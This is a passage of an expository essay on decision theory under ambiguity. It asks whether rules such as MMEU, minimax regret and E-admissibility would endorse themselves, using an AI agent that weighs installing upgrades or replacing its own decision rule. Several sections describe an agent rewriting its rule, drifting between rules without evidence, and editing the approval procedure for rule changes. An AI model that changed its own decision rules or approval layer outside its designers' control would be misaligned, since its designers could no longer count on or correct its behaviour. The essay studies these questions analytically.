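| Either design, by coin toss | Install either | +0.05 | 0.455 to 0.545 |
| Only the first | Refuse | 0 | 0.40 to 0.455 |
| Only the second | Refuse | 0 | 0.545 to 0.60 |

No value of c fits all three problems. The least favourable prior depends on the payoffs and options as well as the evidence, so an agent can't calculate it for a problem it hasn't foreseen. An agent that had become a maximizer with a credence of 0.5 would install the first design even if it were the only one on offer, and would see no reason to change back. The possible expected loss from installing it is 0.06.

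The agent can avoid this with a smaller change, by installing an instruction to accept whichever memory design the coin picks and still using MMEU for everything else. More generally, it could apply MMEU to whole policies and keep to the one it picks, as a resolute agent does, or use the infra-Bayesian update, which has the same effect. The no-gain argument then works for MMEU as well, because any other rule leads to some available policy, and none has a better worst case than the one the agent has already picked. MMEU applied to whole policies is therefore self-endorsing, again assuming that only actions affect payoffs. MMEU applied step by step is also self-endorsing if the credal set is rectangular, though the agent may have to discard knowledge to make it so.

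The result also depends on when the agent changes its rule. Suppose the developers produce a new pair of designs every week, each pair with its own unknown c, and toss a coin for each pair. An MMEU agent that reconsiders its rule after this week's toss still refuses this week's design. But it would install a rule that accepts all later designs, which is worth 2.5 units over the next 50 weeks in the worst case.

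When the only choice is between upgrading and keeping a design of known value, a maximizer that puts every failure probability at the top of the MMEU agent's range makes the same choices as that agent, whatever the gain and loss. It also learns at the same rate if its prior counts two imaginary failures, because its failure probability after n successes is then 2/(n + 2), the upper bound in Walley's model with s = 2. The two agents differ when something pays out on failure. Suppose the range is 0.02 to 0.30, and a bet costs 10 and returns 100 if the new design is faulty. The bet is worth +20 at 0.30 and −8 at 0.02, so the maximizer buys it, and the MMEU agent refuses both the bet and the upgrade.

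A maximizer with the least favourable prior may also be indifferent between options when the MMEU agent strictly prefers one. If the agent could choose which memory design to install, it would get the best worst case by tossing a coin itself, which has an expected utility of 0.05 whatever c is. A maximizer with a credence of 0.5 would value installing the first design outright just as highly, even though that design is worth −0.06 if c is 0.4. The agent would therefore have to copy the instruction to toss the coin as well as the credence.

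Grünwald and Halpern also analyse the Monty Hall problem, where updating can spoil a good plan in a different way. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The agent picks door 1, and a host who knows where the car is opens one of the other doors to show a goat. The agent doesn't know how the host chooses when both of those doors hide goats. Always switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, however the host chooses. But once the host opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 2 could be anything from 1/2 to 1. In the worst case, switching then wins with probability 1/2, the same as tossing a coin between the two closed doors. An agent that applies MMEU only at that point may toss the coin and win half the time. Before the host opens a door, the agent would rather become a maximizer that expects the host to choose at random, because that maximizer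 always switches.

The problem extends beyond MMEU. Elga and Gustafsson designed their money pump to cover even theories of ambiguity aversion that nobody has proposed yet, and any agent vulnerable to it would want to install a rule that keeps the bet the agent now prefers. For each rule of this kind, there is therefore some problem in which an agent following it would choose to replace it.

### Does planning in advance remove the caution?

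Two participants in an online discussion of MMEU disagreed about how much ambiguity aversion remains in an agent that picks its whole policy in advance. One argued that none remains, because such an agent picks a policy that some maximizer would also pick. On this view, the typical refusals appear only if the agent updates.

The other replied with an example based on Sir Percy's tickets. The agent knows how its world works except for one coin's exact probability of landing heads, which is between 0.4 and 0.6. There are three possible cases: someone will offer it the ticket on heads, someone will offer it the ticket on tails, or the world will split into two copies of the agent, each offered a different ticket. The agent calculates which case is true before it picks a policy, then refuses the ticket unless the world splits. It is still averse to ambiguity. An ordinary maximizer could match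 it in any single case, but none makes the same choices in all three.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the calculation counts as learning. Suppose the agent picked its policy before calculating and considered an offer of heads and an offer of tails equally likely. The unknown probability would cancel, as it does with the memory designs, and the agent would plan to buy either ticket. If it couldn't assign probabilities to the two offers, the worst case of buying would be −0.06, and it would plan to refuse. A maximizer would also plan to refuse if it believed that the seller knew which side was more likely and offered a ticket on the other side. Planning in advance therefore removes the agent's caution only about uncertainties that cancel across the situations it plans for, and they cancel only if the agent has some idea of how likely those situations are.

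### Minimax regret and the menu of rules

An agent that uses minimax regret compares its rule with the available alternatives, so adding a new rule can change how it ranks the old ones. Suppose its present rule would keep its design in all future choices, for a utility of 0. A bold rule would accept ordinary upgrades, and a search rule would look for radical designs and install them.

| | New designs mostly work | New designs mostly fail | Largest regret without the search rule | Largest regret with it |
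|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 0 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Bold rule | +6 | −8 | 8 | 14 |
| Search rule | +20 | −60 | – | 60 |

When the agent can choose only between its present rule and the bold rule, it keeps its present one. If someone also proposes the search rule, the agent installs the bold rule, although it has learned nothing about new designs. This change is harder to reverse than the earlier one, where a reckless upgrade changed the agent's choice among upgrades but the agent could choose differently next time, once that upgrade was gone. If someone withdraws the search rule, a minimax-regret agent would prefer its old rule again, but this agent no longer uses minimax regret.

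The agent could protect itself by measuring regret against every policy it could carry out, including those that no proposed rule leads to. A newly proposed rule then adds nothing to the menu, and no rule can lead to a policy with a smaller maximum regret than the one the agent has picked. This form of minimax regret is self-endorsing, but it isn't necessarily more cautious, since the radical designs would have been on the menu from the start and the present rule would always have had a regret of 20. An agent can't list every available policy, so in practice its standard will depend on which ones it has considered. If the policy it picks is a lottery, it still has to bind itself to the lottery's result.

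### Permission to change, and drift

Suppose an agent uses E-admissibility and keeps its design whenever the rule permits both keeping it and upgrading. The agent considers becoming a maximizer that puts the failure probability in the running example at 0.08 and would install the upgrade. For this choice, replacing its rule is worth exactly as much as upgrading, so under either E-admissibility or maximality the agent may keep its rule or replace it, just as it may keep its design or upgrade.

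An agent with this permission can drift from one rule to another without any new evidence. The drift is also likely to stop at an arbitrary rule, because some of the rules it may adopt do not permit further change. The new maximizer, for example, estimates that going back to the old rule would lose 2 units, so it remains a maximizer. If the agent had considered MMEU first, it might have adopted and kept that rule instead. If the agent has a one-in-ten chance each day of adopting a self-endorsing rule, it has only about a 4 percent chance of still having its permissive rule after 30 days.

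Sometimes the agent has to change something about itself and is not merely permitted to. Under every c, a plan to install whichever of the two memory designs the coin picks is better than refusing both. After the toss, refusing is permissible again, whichever design the coin picked. If the agent's tie-break is to refuse, it foresees getting 0, when committing to the plan would have given it 0.05 under every probability. Grünwald and Halpern point out that Walley, who defended this way of comparing policies, showed that under it an agent should always update every member of its set. An MMEU agent comes to prefer refusing after the toss, but this agent never does. It can therefore keep its rule and change only the tie-break, so that among permissible options it takes the one it had planned to take.

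Bewley's rule prevents this drift. If the present rule is the status quo, the agent adopts neither MMEU nor the maximizer's rule, because neither is better than the present rule under every probability in the agent's set.

This stability has drawbacks. Suppose an alternative rule would gain 29 units if a certain design works and lose 71 if it fails. The alternative is better than the present rule at every failure probability below 0.29, but an agent whose range of failure probabilities extends to 0.30 keeps the present rule. The agent would keep a worse tie-break just as firmly if its developers had happened to give it one. Bewley's rule also protects the status quo only while the agent is using that rule. If somebody else replaces the rule, the agent judges the change by the new one.

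### Lewis on immodest methods

In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, the philosopher David Lewis (1971) asked how much it matters whether a method recommends itself. He was writing about *inductive methods*, systematic ways of getting from evidence to degrees of belief. A person can use such a method to estimate anything, including the accuracy of inductive methods. Lewis called a method *immodest* if someone who used it would estimate that it is at least as accurate as any rival.

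Immodesty alone is a poor reason to trust a method. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes". He compares choosing a method to choosing a consumer magazine when the only guides are consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. You would need to know which one to read to find out which one to read.

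If a method is not immodest, however, you have good reason to distrust it. If you trust a method that rates some rival as more accurate, you should switch to that rival. Likewise, you can't keep trusting a magazine completely after it has advised you to buy a different one. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for stable trust but not sufficient.

He then tested the condition on a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. For upgrades that either work or fail, such a method puts the probability that the next one fails at

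(a + λ/2)/(n + λ),

where a is the number of failures in n past cases and λ determines how slowly the agent learns from experience. This is Walley's formula with t fixed at one half. Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error of a method's estimates, and proved that for any sample exactly one value of λ is immodest. When the sample is empty or contains only one kind of result, that value is 0.

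This result is alarming for an agent whose upgrades have all succeeded. After one success, an agent using λ = 2 gives the next upgrade a 1/3 probability of failing. An agent using λ = 0 gives it a probability of exactly 0, and would install it even if failure would lose a million units. Lewis considered the λ = 0 method extremely unreasonable, but he kept the requirement of immodesty and blamed the measure of accuracy. His *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974) reports Stephen Spielman's remedy, which is to ignore a method's accuracy in circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. Spielman proved that every method in Carnap's family is then immodest on any evidence, so the requirement that had selected only λ = 0 under the first measure no longer excludes any of them.

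Self-endorsement is even easier to achieve for decision rules, because they don't share a measure of success. Lewis's methods are all scored on accuracy, whereas a maximizer scores rules by expected utility and an MMEU agent scores them by the worst case. A maximizer that puts a failure probability at 0.02 when it is really 0.30 still endorses its own rule. An MMEU agent with a range from 0.02 to 0.09 would accept the same upgrades and could also endorse its own rule. An agent could follow the rule "install every upgrade, but never change this rule", which passes the self-endorsement test because it forbids the only change that would count as failing.

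Failing the test is more informative. If an agent applies MMEU one step at a time, its designers can't count on its caution lasting, since the agent may replace the rule as soon as it foresees something like the toss between memory designs. They would have to find out what the agent would become. But this failure doesn't show that worst-case reasoning is wrong, because an agent can fix it by applying the same standard to whole policies.

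### Choosing a rule for choosing rules

An agent that compares its decision rule with others needs a rule for the comparison, and it may be unsure about that rule too. Lin describes this regress in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*. People make every decision in some way, and choosing that way is another decision they have to make in some way.

Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, uses the regress to argue that at least one rule applies to agents whatever they believe about it. If rules applied only to agents that believed them, an agent that doubted a rule would need a higher rule that took its doubts into account, and it might doubt that one too. An agent at least slightly uncertain at every level would never be permitted to do anything. Tarsney rejects this result because it must sometimes be possible to choose rationally. He also cites Elga's view that certain rules for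 forming beliefs "must be dogmatic with respect to their own correctness".

Philosophers have proposed several ways to stop this regress. One hope is that the scores converge at higher levels. Suppose an agent is unsure whether to score the upgrade at +2, as a maximizer with a failure probability of 0.08 does, or at −20, as under MMEU. It is also unsure whether to give the higher score a weight of 0.7 or 0.5 when combining the two, which would produce −4.6 or −9. Combining those results with the same two weights gives −5.9 and −6.8, and further levels converge to about −6.25. Keeping the current design scores 0 at every level, so the agent keeps it.

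Tarsney discusses a proof that scores converge under certain conditions, one of which is that every rule gives a score strictly between the highest and lowest scores below it. A worst-case rule violates this condition because it takes the lowest score. If the agent takes seriously, at every level, both a rule that picks the lowest score and one that picks the highest, the scores stay at −20 and +2 forever. If the second rule instead averages the scores equally, the average falls from −9 to −14.5 and then towards −20. The levels then agree in the end, but on the answer MMEU gave at the start, which someone who doubted MMEU would hardly accept as fair.

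The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggests that an agent can act on a rule as long as its doubts about the rule aren't conscious. For example, he wouldn't bet his life on the names of a guitar's strings, but he can play a chord without wondering about them. *Should you look before you leap*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, notes that people mostly act without using a rule for choosing among rules, and use one only very occasionally. Sepielli concedes that his suggestion explains how people manage to act but not why acting on an unexamined rule isn't reckless. Lin asks what makes it rational to stop deliberating, and answers that an agent may stop once further deliberation is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available actions.

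Tarsney stops at the second level. He holds that every agent should pick the option that is best on average across the theories of value it finds plausible, even if it doubts that this is the right way to choose. An agent that is unsure whether to follow MMEU or expected utility has doubts about what rationality requires, not about what is valuable, so it should maximize expected value anyway. A defender of MMEU could accept that the regress has to stop and still ask why it should stop at averaging instead of at the worst case. Tarsney treats the averaging formula as a working hypothesis about the principle, so his argument against the regress doesn't depend on it.

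In a program, the regress stops at the procedure that runs when someone proposes a new decision rule. If the agent can't edit that procedure, it applies regardless of what the agent comes to believe about it, much like the rule Tarsney has in mind. If the agent can edit it, the approval layer needs a standard for accepting the edit, and the designers have to choose that standard too.
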